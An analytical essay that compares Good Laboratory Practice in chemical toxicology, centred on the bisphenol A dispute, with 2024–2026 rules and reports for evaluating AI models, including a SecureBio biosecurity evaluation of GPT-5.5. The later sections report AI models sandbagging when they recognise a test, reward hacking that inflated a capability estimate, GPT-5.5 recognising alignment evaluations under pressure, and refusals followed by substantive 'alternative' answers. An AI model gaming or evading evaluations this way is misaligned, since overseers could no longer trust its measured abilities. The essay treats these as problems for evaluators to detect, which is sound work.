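| The study had no dedicated tests of brain or behaviour | It left out the largest part of the low-dose literature | Separate guidelines cover those effects | Which hazards need data |

The most important scientific dispute was over estradiol. Myers and colleagues cited earlier studies in which BPA was about 1,000 times weaker than potent oestrogens. If the mice needed roughly 100 micrograms of estradiol to respond, they would need about 100 milligrams of BPA, far more than anyone eats. Tyl answered that food was the right route because people swallow BPA, and that the gut and liver inactivate most of it. In an earlier study, she had also seen a response to estradiol at a tenth of the control concentration.

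The meaning of the negative result depends on why the dose had to be high. If the gut and liver were destroying the hormone, they would protect people as well, and the result is reassuring. If this laboratory's mice were unusually insensitive, or its feed made them so, the result is weak evidence about people. Even thorough records could not show which explanation is right, so another experiment would be needed.

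The data on prostate weights favor the critics. The prostates of Tyl's untreated males weighed about 74 milligrams on average at 18 weeks. She said this was well within the range from other laboratories, but the only higher figure in her table, 105 milligrams, came from 77-week-old mice, and none of the others exceeded 59 milligrams. The heavy prostates are a good reason to doubt that this study could detect a small change in prostate weight. They do not prove that technicians dissected the mice badly, since the tissue slides showed no sign of it.

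The dispute over the males' ages falls under GLP. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) noted that Tyl's original article put one group of males at about 14 weeks, her later commentary said 18, and her testimony to an FDA panel said 24. They asked for a review of the original data. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Tyl (2010) gave the correct range and reported that FDA auditors had spent 11 days at RTI in 2009 inspecting the records of the rat and mouse studies and had made no adverse findings about either. Archived dates of birth and death can resolve such a question even when a scientist's public statements conflict. The audit could not show that the mice were sensitive enough, and FDA's auditors had no reason to examine that.

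### What each side confused

In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), from five trade associations, agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for using a study but thought that GLP studies deserved more weight. Their best argument was that a regulator can inspect all the raw data from a GLP study and redo the analysis, while journal reviewers normally see a summary of an experiment and seldom examine the laboratory records.

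The critics largely accepted this. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) replied that they had never challenged the original purpose of GLP, which was to make fraud less likely. They also suggested that contamination might explain the heavy prostates and the weak response to oestrogen, because a fire involving polycarbonate had released BPA into the RTI laboratory about three years before the mouse experiments. If so, the fault lay in the study's conditions, not its design, and GLP would have been the right set of rules to catch it.

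Both sides also credited or blamed GLP for things that Test Guidelines determine. Becker and colleagues wrote that GLP requires adequate group sizes, but the minimum of 20 pregnant females per group comes from the guidelines for reproductive toxicity tests. Tyl credited GLP with "verification of valid study design". Myers and colleagues blamed "GLP protocols" for old-fashioned measurements, although a laboratory can use the newest measurements and still follow GLP. The confusion was understandable, since studies commissioned by companies usually follow both sets of rules and university studies usually follow neither. People on both sides came to use "GLP study" to mean a large, standardised industry study.

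The critics were right on their main point, that GLP compliance does not show that a test can detect the hazard. Their opponents were also right that a published article gives a regulator less to check than a GLP archive does, and that small experiments need replication. Tyl listed several low-dose findings that other laboratories had failed to reproduce, including vom Saal's report of enlarged prostates at 2 and 20 micrograms of BPA. A 2011 review, *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, called it naive to explain the disagreement by funding alone, because exploratory and guideline studies have different goals and work under different conditions.

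How far regulators used GLP to exclude studies is also disputed. Becker and colleagues (2010) denied wanting to exclude university studies in advance. But according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, a paper by critics of the agencies, EFSA and FDA promised to consider all the data and then did not use nearly 1,000 BPA studies because they did not meet the GLP criterion.

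In *Qualichem In Vivo* (2014), Maxim and van der Sluijs asked outside experts to rate the quality of two studies important in European decisions, one of them Tyl's rat study. The experts' ratings contradicted the agencies' assessments. Only 13 of the 64 scientists approached took part, so people with strong views may have been overrepresented.

### The CLARITY-BPA programme

American agencies tried to settle the argument with a joint experiment. The *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (2015) describes an attempt to combine guideline studies, which use validated measurements, with smaller university studies, which often use new techniques to investigate how a chemical acts. FDA's toxicology centre would run a large GLP study in rats, and university scientists would use their own methods to study animals and tissue from the same programme.

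The FDA scientists gave rats BPA at one of five daily doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram. Dosing began during the mothers' pregnancy. Some offspring stopped receiving BPA at weaning, and others continued for up to two years. Two other groups received a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control. The university laboratories worked on coded samples and had to submit their raw data to a government database before they learned which animals had received BPA. These rules protected their results from bias and later alteration without requiring every university to set up a full GLP system.

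The programme published the GLP study in 2018. It reported few effects that it could distinguish from normal variation, mostly at the highest dose. But among females that stopped receiving BPA at weaning, malignant mammary tumours were more common at 2.5 micrograms, the lowest dose, than in the untreated group. The programme doubted that BPA was the cause because there was no such increase at higher doses. FDA concluded that its authorised uses of BPA remained safe.

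Several of the university groups reported effects at 2.5 micrograms, including changes in the brain, prostate and mammary gland. Many of them also rejected the idea that an effect must grow with the dose, because hormones can act differently at low and high doses. On that view, the tumours at the lowest dose were a reason for concern.

CLARITY-BPA therefore narrowed the dispute but did not end it. Both groups had used rats from the same programme, with the same doses, so poor records or a different source of animals could no longer explain the disagreement. They still disagreed about which measurements matter and what pattern of results counts as evidence of harm, which are questions of method and interpretation that GLP does not cover.

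### EFSA's 2023 reassessment

EFSA changed its position much more than FDA did. In *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), it set the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Its 2006 limit was 50 micrograms and its temporary 2015 limit was 4 micrograms, which are 250,000 and 20,000 times the 2023 figure.

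This time EFSA wrote a protocol for selecting and judging evidence and consulted the public on it before starting the assessment. Its reviewers rated each relevant animal study for internal validity (how well the experiment guarded against bias) and external validity (how well the result applies to people). They still used the Klimisch categories for studies of genetic damage.

The new limit comes from a university study in mice, in which exposure before and after birth increased the number of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. EFSA calculated a human equivalent dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day and divided it by 50 to allow for uncertainty, which gives 0.16, rounded to 0.2. The factor of 50 included an extra factor of two because other effects might occur at lower doses. Average dietary exposure in Europe was at least 100 times the new limit in every age group.

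A study like this would probably have carried little weight under the approach that Myers and colleagues had criticised. But dropping GLP as a filter does not explain the whole change, because EFSA also had more than 800 newer studies to consider and chose a different effect as the most sensitive.

Germany's BfR disagreed with EFSA. It questioned whether a rise in Th17 cells shows harm and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) called for criteria for the studies on which regulators base such limits. In December 2024 the European Commission in effect sided with EFSA by banning BPA from most materials that touch food.

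BfR's objection to relying on one effect in one kind of mouse has some merit. A regulator that stops using GLP status as a shortcut also needs another way to judge studies, and EFSA's detailed appraisal took years. Even so, the disagreement between EFSA and BfR is more useful than an argument about GLP status because it concerns whether BPA harms people.

### An alternative that joins competence and conduct

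The doubts about Tyl's prostate weights were partly about technical skill, which accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 addresses directly. The accreditation body issues a scope of accreditation, which lists the tests a laboratory is competent to perform. It reassesses the laboratory periodically and may require proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same samples and compare results.

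*A comparison of the complimentary and different issues in ISO/IEC 17025* (Engelhard, Feller and Nizri, 2003) describes how the standard also covers validation of test methods and the uncertainty of results, along with record-keeping matters that overlap with GLP, such as document control and internal audits. An accreditor therefore considers method and conduct together. This suits a laboratory that runs the same test every day, such as one that checks a factory's products. A customer can look up the laboratory's scope of accreditation and know that outsiders have examined its ability to do that test.

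It suits toxicology less well. A long animal study can combine chemical analysis, blood tests and tissue examination, and the OECD's 2016 paper points out that a laboratory may develop some of these measurements for one chemical and never use them again. A list of approved tests would be a poor guide to the quality of such a study.

The OECD's *The Use of Laboratory Accreditation with Reference to GLP Compliance Monitoring* (1994) found that the predecessor of the accreditation standard ISO/IEC 17025 did not include study plans or a Study Director, and was less strict than GLP about archives and internal audits of every study. Regulators were therefore unlikely to accept safety data produced under accreditation alone. By 2016 the OECD thought that ISO/IEC 17025 could work well for some simpler tests, such as measurements of physical and chemical properties, but noted that national law might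 still require GLP.

Accreditation bodies have their own international agreement, under which they evaluate each other and recognise results from each other's accredited laboratories. Whoever uses a result still decides whether to accept it, so the agreement gives a company less certainty than the OECD's does.

Proficiency testing could have helped with the prostate dispute. Tyl mentioned that her laboratory had produced some of the most precise prostate weights among 17 laboratories in a trial of a different test, although that trial used rats. A similar comparison in mice could have shown whether her technicians were including extra tissue, but not whether those mice were suitable for detecting the effects of BPA.

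## From 2024 to 2026: AI evaluators write rules for conduct and reporting

AI hazard evaluation has no agreed set of test methods and no agreed rules for conducting tests. Since 2024, lawmakers, standards bodies, outside evaluators and AI developers have published rules or advice on how to evaluate models. Most of these are voluntary, and some are drafts. They cover what a report should contain in much more detail than how to run and check the evaluation, and they often treat test design and conduct as one subject.

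### European law and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. El Filali and Bedar think regulators hold back because evaluation changes quickly and depends on how each system is built, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. The OECD faced the same problem with chemical tests and put its methods in a collection that officials can amend.

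Article 55 of the AI Act could cover method, conduct or both, because "protocol" is as ambiguous there as it is in American pesticide rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act was just as broad, and EPA still wrote separate rules for method and conduct, so European officials could probably do the same without changing the AI Act.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. An evaluation has internal validity if the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as a missing file. It has external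 validity if the result also holds in real use, and it is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get the same result.

In chemical testing, the Test Guideline and the validation behind it would mostly cover the first two. Reproducibility also depends on conduct, because nobody can repeat an evaluation without a record of the exact model, prompts and settings. An assessor has to judge all three qualities, whereas GLP mostly requires specific acts, such as signing a study plan, which an inspector can check without being an expert on the test.

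### Advice on choosing and running a test

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmarks, which are test suites that software scores automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. It accepted comments until 31 March 2026 and had apparently not issued a final version by July, when the Network's guidance still cited the January draft.

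The draft follows the order of an evaluator's work, so it covers the choice of test, its design, its conduct and its reporting in one document. This is convenient for a small team, and the OECD's guidance on cell tests combines subjects for the same reason. The draft focuses on what models can do. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers, argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective as well as accuracy. A model that usually completes a task may still fail unpredictably.

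The Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) calls the guidance the Network's first best practice document and reports that members finished it around the time of their Seoul meeting. The guidance is written for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model, and is meant for use with existing tests.

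The Network advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks and record what each is claimed to measure and how accurate that claim is. They should read some of the questions where they can. They should also check whether the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them, and whether the questions may have been in a model's training data. If software grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

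The guidance defines an evaluation protocol as all the procedures carried out during an evaluation, including which questions to use, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. In chemical testing, most of these would be in the Test Guideline. Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do.

The Network's advice on changes made during an evaluation is the closest match to GLP. An evaluator may need to adjust prompts after seeing the first results, for example because the model misunderstood the task. The Network advises recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the final version was a fair test. A GLP study plan amendment serves a similar purpose, but the Study Director must also sign and date it.

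The guidance does not cover interpreting results or building new tests. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It refers evaluators to other documents for AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps, although many of its practices apply to agents too. These exclusions cover much of hazard evaluation. For example, testing whether a model can break into a computer network usually requires an agent, and whether a model deceives its users is a matter of how it tends to behave. UK AISI reports that members in Seoul discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents and mapped out future best practices.

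NIST has meanwhile published a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which favours variety over standard tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own objectives. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

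A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot suits its patients has good reason to build its own assessment. The Test Guidelines, by contrast, standardise tests so that regulators can compare results across chemicals. If every organisation designs its own test, shared conduct rules could still help readers trust the records, but they would not make the scores comparable.

### Rules for outside evaluators

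The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) comes closest to a set of conduct rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations". The Forum's founding members include the evaluation groups METR and Transluce, the research institute RAND, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

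SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard under five headings:

- **Access.** SecureBio tests versions of a model close to the one the developer will release. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
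- **Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses funding and other possible conflicts.
- **Autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports.
- **Methods and results.** It discloses which evaluations it ran, with which tools and settings, and what it found.
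- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can identify confidential business information before publication, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

SecureBio has also added practices of its own. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the questions it shares, since a model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them before. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. It publishes corrections to its reports.

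AEF-1 is stricter than GLP about the evaluator's independence from the product's maker, since GLP allows in-house testing. But an outside evaluator can still be careless or dishonest, as IBT was. The five headings mainly protect an honest evaluator from pressure or poor access, while GLP also guards against misconduct by the laboratory itself.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers a developer's advice, beginning with the claim an evaluation is meant to support. An evaluator may want to know the most a model can do, how several models compare, or whether a model's safeguards resist attack. Each claim needs a different harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Using the same harness for every model suits a comparison but may understate what one of them can do.

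OpenAI also wants evaluators to check samples from every assessment for known problems. Models may refuse the task, remember the answers from training, or deliberately perform badly because they recognise a test. The task may be impossible. A model may also get credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR found this when it estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the successes that came from reward hacking.

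OpenAI says any future standard should require reports to cover the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The company also describes what it provides to outside evaluators, including advice on getting the best performance from its models and, where needed, records of a model's intermediate reasoning. It does not promise to publish their findings. Like a sponsor under GLP, OpenAI has useful knowledge of its own models and an interest in the result.

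### Sorting the provisions

The table groups the main provisions by the kind of decision they govern. The AEF-1 entries are based on SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard.

| Document | Provision | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Use standardised protocols and tools | Test design, perhaps conduct |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Show internal and external validity | Test design |
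| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Show reproducibility | Conduct and reporting |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Define objectives and select benchmarks | Test choice |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Implement and run the evaluation | Test design and conduct |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Analyse and report results | Interpretation and reporting |
| NIST AI 200-2 draft | Build an assessment around the organisation's objectives | Test choice and test design |
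| Network guidance | Record what each candidate benchmark measures | Test choice |
| Network guidance | Grade every model by the same rules | Test design |
| Network guidance | Record each change to the protocol | Conduct |
| AEF-1 | Obtain enough access to the model | Conduct |
| AEF-1 | Accept no funding that depends on the results | Conduct |
| AEF-1 | Keep control of methods | Test choice and test design |
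| AEF-1 | Keep control of analysis and writing | Interpretation and reporting |
| AEF-1 | Disclose evaluations, settings and results | Reporting |
| OpenAI guidance | Match the harness to the claim | Test design |
| OpenAI guidance | Check samples for reward hacking and other problems | Conduct |
| OpenAI guidance | Describe the claim, system, budget and checks | Reporting |

Some of these labels are debatable. Checking for reward hacking is part of running an evaluation, but evaluators need to understand the particular test to know what to look for. Measuring the concentration of a test solution is similarly hard to classify under GLP.

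For chemicals, legal data requirements determine which hazards a company must investigate. NIST and the Network instead let the evaluator decide what to measure, and then offer advice on choosing a benchmark.

### STREAM, a standard for reports

The rules for reporting are the most detailed. The Canadian government department ISED explains in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that good disclosure helps readers interpret a result, judge the quality of the evaluation, decide on deployment and, where feasible, repeat the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns these aims into a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. Researchers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from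 government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Category | Items | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger and capability in question; which results would confirm or rule out concern; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; how the grading rules came about; who or what graded the answers, and how; how well graders agreed |
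| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; which safeguards were active; the techniques used to draw out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored, who they were and how they differed from the AI test, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions; what would prove them wrong; predictions; time allowed for interpretation before release; disagreements |

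The checklist has 28 items, but several are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to automatic ones, and a report either describes its human baseline or explains why it has none. For each item, a report can earn partial credit for a minimum of detail and full credit for more.

Publishing a sample question about biological weapons might help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party. The reader then relies on someone who has seen the omitted material, much as a chemical regulator relies on an inspector who has seen the raw data.

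STREAM covers "the quality of *reporting*, not the quality of the underlying evaluations", so a report could satisfy every item while describing a test too easy to reveal any danger. The critics of Tyl's BPA studies made a similar point about GLP.

Some items may still influence conduct. For example, a developer that has to state how long it allowed for interpreting results before release has a reason to allow more time. The report should also state whether the developer decided in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong. Readers have to take the developer's word for any detail that a third party has not vouched for.

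### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two analysts scored the report independently. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

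Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and eight were fully met for at least one evaluation. (The total is probably 23 rather than 28 because some items are alternatives.) Individual evaluations met fewer criteria. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, the best in the o3 report 11 of 20, and the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23.

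No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would disprove its conclusions about the model's capabilities. The missing elicitation details matter most for a low score, which may reflect weak elicitation rather than a weak model.

The three companies omitted different information even when they used versions of the same test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reports gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

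The Gemini 2.5 Pro results were hard to interpret because Google DeepMind left out human scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

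The o3 report shows how much a test's format can affect its results. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format did not show o3's improvement, probably because neither model could score much higher on it.

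OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation because it came out after the o3 report. STREAM would have required a note that the format differed from the usual one, but only a rule about the test itself could have required the harder format. The OECD gives different methods for the same hazard their own numbers or describes them separately within one guideline, so a regulator can tell which one a laboratory used.

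Reed and colleagues singled out a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, used to evaluate Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required simple recall or planning. Readers could have learned a good deal from one question with the dangerous details removed, and the rest of the test would have stayed private.

The three authors also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring required subjective judgement. They chose reports among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard has improved reporting.

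### Agreement on good practice

Evals-Consensus is a broader project to find out which practices evaluators and users of evaluations can agree on. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, reported its start. The project used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The organisers registered their procedure in advance and invited people from governance, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice.

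Evals-Consensus then published its first guidance after a public consultation, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and individuals and organisations from around the world signed a statement supporting it. This work is probably the source of a figure that circulated in 2026, that 27 of 32 candidate practices won agreement across four stakeholder groups. That connection is an inference, because neither issue of the digest gives those numbers.

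Evaluators can agree on a practice and still not follow it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each result came with basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the prompt format and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outside parties supplied 16.6 percent.

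For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of the cases. Most of these benchmarks are presumably unrelated to hazards, and the automatic collection may have missed settings published elsewhere. Even so, gaps this large suggest that the problem extends well beyond three model reports.

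Reuel and colleagues also chose to leave most conduct out of the cards. They reviewed 52 papers and found 730 recommendations, including some on commitments before a run, pilot tests and changes during a run. The cards include only items likely to appear in published material, because requiring more might discourage evaluators from using them. This is a sensible way to get a reporting tool adopted, but a complete card can still describe an evaluation whose conduct nobody has checked.

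### What the AI documents lack beside GLP

The next table compares the main duties under GLP with the closest provisions in the AI documents. It draws on STREAM's full checklist, OpenAI's guidance, SecureBio's account of AEF-1, the Network's guidance, and some proposals from researchers.

| GLP duty | Closest AI provision | What GLP adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed study plan | PREP-Eval, a voluntary protocol for registering a plan in advance | A binding duty, with a signature before work begins |
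| Signed amendments | The Network's advice to record each change | A named person who justifies the change |
| One Study Director | The auditor's identity, in *Audit Cards* | One person who answers for the whole study |
| Quality assurance | STREAM's item on quality control of grading rules | Staff who take no part in the study and check all of it |
| Master schedule | SecureBio's disclosure of the evaluations it ran | A list of every study at the site |
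| Archive | Run logging, in the framework behind *Evaluation Cards* | A duty to keep raw data and supporting records |
| Government inspection | STREAM's third-party statements | Inspectors who visit and compare records with reports |

Of the GLP requirements, the study plan has the closest counterpart in AI evaluation. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a checklist for planning and reporting an evaluation. It emphasises registering the plan before most of the work begins, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

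None of STREAM's 28 items, OpenAI's guidance or SecureBio's published practices includes independent quality assurance inside the evaluating organisation. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for problems, but it does not require the reviewers to be uninvolved in the evaluation. SecureBio is independent of the developer, which is a different safeguard. *Audit Cards* (2025) comes closer, proposing that reports describe process integrity and review mechanisms as well as the auditor's identity. But a report could meet that proposal by stating that nobody had reviewed the work. Some evaluators may well have internal reviewers anyway, but readers have no reason to assume so from these documents.

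The lack of a master schedule makes selective reporting hard to detect. Suppose a developer runs twelve biological evaluations and publishes the nine with reassuring results. Its report could satisfy every STREAM item for those nine, and readers would not know about the other three. Under GLP, the laboratory's master schedule would list all twelve, and an inspector could ask about the unpublished three. SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran, but it publishes its own reports only when it considers disclosure appropriate, and its practices do not include a public list of every assessment.

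STREAM, OpenAI and SecureBio also do not require anyone to keep the raw records for a set time. For an AI evaluation, these would include the model's complete answers, the version of the test, the settings and the grades. SecureBio keeps a dated log of changes to its published practices, but the log does not preserve the data from an assessment. If someone questioned a score two years later, as vom Saal and Myers questioned the ages of Tyl's mice, the evaluator might no longer have the files needed to check it.

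None of the voluntary documents sets up government inspection. The European Commission has appointed a panel of independent experts under the AI Act, whose tasks include grading model capability and enforcing transparency rules, according to the June digest. Such a panel would be closer to a receiving authority than to a GLP inspectorate.

These gaps matter most for tests that developers run on their own models. AEF-1 applies only to third-party evaluations, whereas GLP also covers a chemical company's own laboratory. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) found that industry participants rely heavily on internal safety evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny.

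*Between Rigor and Reality* also found no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. The OECD set a cut-off date for its lethal-dose test, but an AI developer can keep reporting a benchmark long after it has stopped distinguishing between models. A working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) may provide more guidance on biological tests. It is preparing voluntary advice on methods along with conventions for reporting, so it too is handling both subjects in one project.

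The AI documents also address the possibility that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, a problem that GLP did not have to cover. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities or block release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an evaluation of its alignment, compared with none in a version without that pressure. These signs make the result harder to interpret, and an evaluator who kept only the scores would have lost them.

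## One AI hazard evaluation under separate test and conduct rules

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested it for knowledge and skills that could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from 2 to 9 April 2026 and later published a report. The evaluation is a good example for separating test rules from conduct rules, as was done with the Ames study, because an outside group ran it, much of it used fixed questions, and the scores are public.

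### What SecureBio did and found

SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four sets of questions and ran each set at least ten times. For some questions, the model had to pick every correct answer from a list. For others, it had to write an answer, which SecureBio graded against a list of points the answer had to include or avoid. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

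| Question set | What it covers | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, especially fixing failed experiments | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory methods | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected dangerous viruses | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

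The model outscored nearly all the human experts who had answered the same questions, though many of them had taken only part of a set. SecureBio also ran two tests of the model as an agent with software tools, one with three tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation and the other with nine tasks in protein design. The model performed well on both but refused so many of the protein tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them. Three scientists also talked with the two checkpoints for about 22 hours. The models usually gave safer answers to risky requests, but some of those answers still contained information with dangerous uses.

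SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern. For a chemical, the receiving authority would make that judgement.

### Dividing the evaluation between two rules

| Rule | What it would fix | What SecureBio reported |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tasks | Topics for every set; the number of questions for two of the four |
| Test | Scoring | Answer formats; results with and without refusals for the agent tests |
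| Test | Repeats | At least ten runs |
| Test | Human baselines | The model's rank among experts, but not how many experts took each set |
| Test | Validity criteria | None stated |
| Conduct | Signed plan | Not mentioned |
| Conduct | Named responsible person | Not mentioned |
| Conduct | Logged runs | Staff read transcripts; no word on whether they kept them |
| Conduct | Recorded deviations | Not mentioned |
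| Conduct | Independent checks | Not mentioned |
| Conduct | Archive | Not mentioned |

SecureBio may well have had a plan, internal reviewers and an archive. Under GLP it would have had to document all three, and an inspector could have asked to see them.

The missing validity criteria belong in the rules for the test. An evaluator could run an older model with a known score alongside the new one, as a positive control is run in an Ames study. If the older model scored far below its usual level, something would be wrong with the evaluation software, and the new score would not count. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with many other models but did not say whether it reran any of them as a check.

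SecureBio did make one validity judgement of this kind. Its BioTIER test has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was tested with OpenAI's filters and GPT-5.5 without them, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse prompts once released. If a written rule required both models to have the same safeguards, evaluators would not have to notice such differences each time.

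The test rule would also have to define how refusals affect a score. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times. It begins 12 attempts with a refusal but still solves the task in five of them, and it solves six of the other eight. Its score is 55 percent if every solution counts, 75 percent if the evaluator leaves out the 12 attempts with refusals, and 30 percent if every refusal counts as a failure. This problem came up in one task in the protein tests, where GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but often went on to give an "alternative" that met many of the scoring criteria.

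The choice can change how models rank. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 percent on the World Class Bio questions it answered, well ahead of the newer GPT-5.5. But it refused about 16 percent of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 53 percent, roughly level with GPT-5.5.

A plan signed before 2 April would have named the checkpoint to test, the number of runs, the tools and the treatment of refusals. SecureBio ran the protein tasks at least 20 times on GPT-5.5 but ten times on every other model, and the plan would have shown whether it had always intended to. It may instead have added runs after seeing how often the model refused. Both are reasonable, but adding runs later would need an amendment with a reason, because an evaluator who adds runs until the average looks right can bias the result.

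An independent reader would probably have caught some slips in SecureBio's report. It gives the pathogen test two names, and its text says GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert on World Class Bio, while a caption makes an exception for one expert who answered only two questions. Neither slip affects the conclusions, but a mistake in copying a score could, and readers would be much less likely to spot it.

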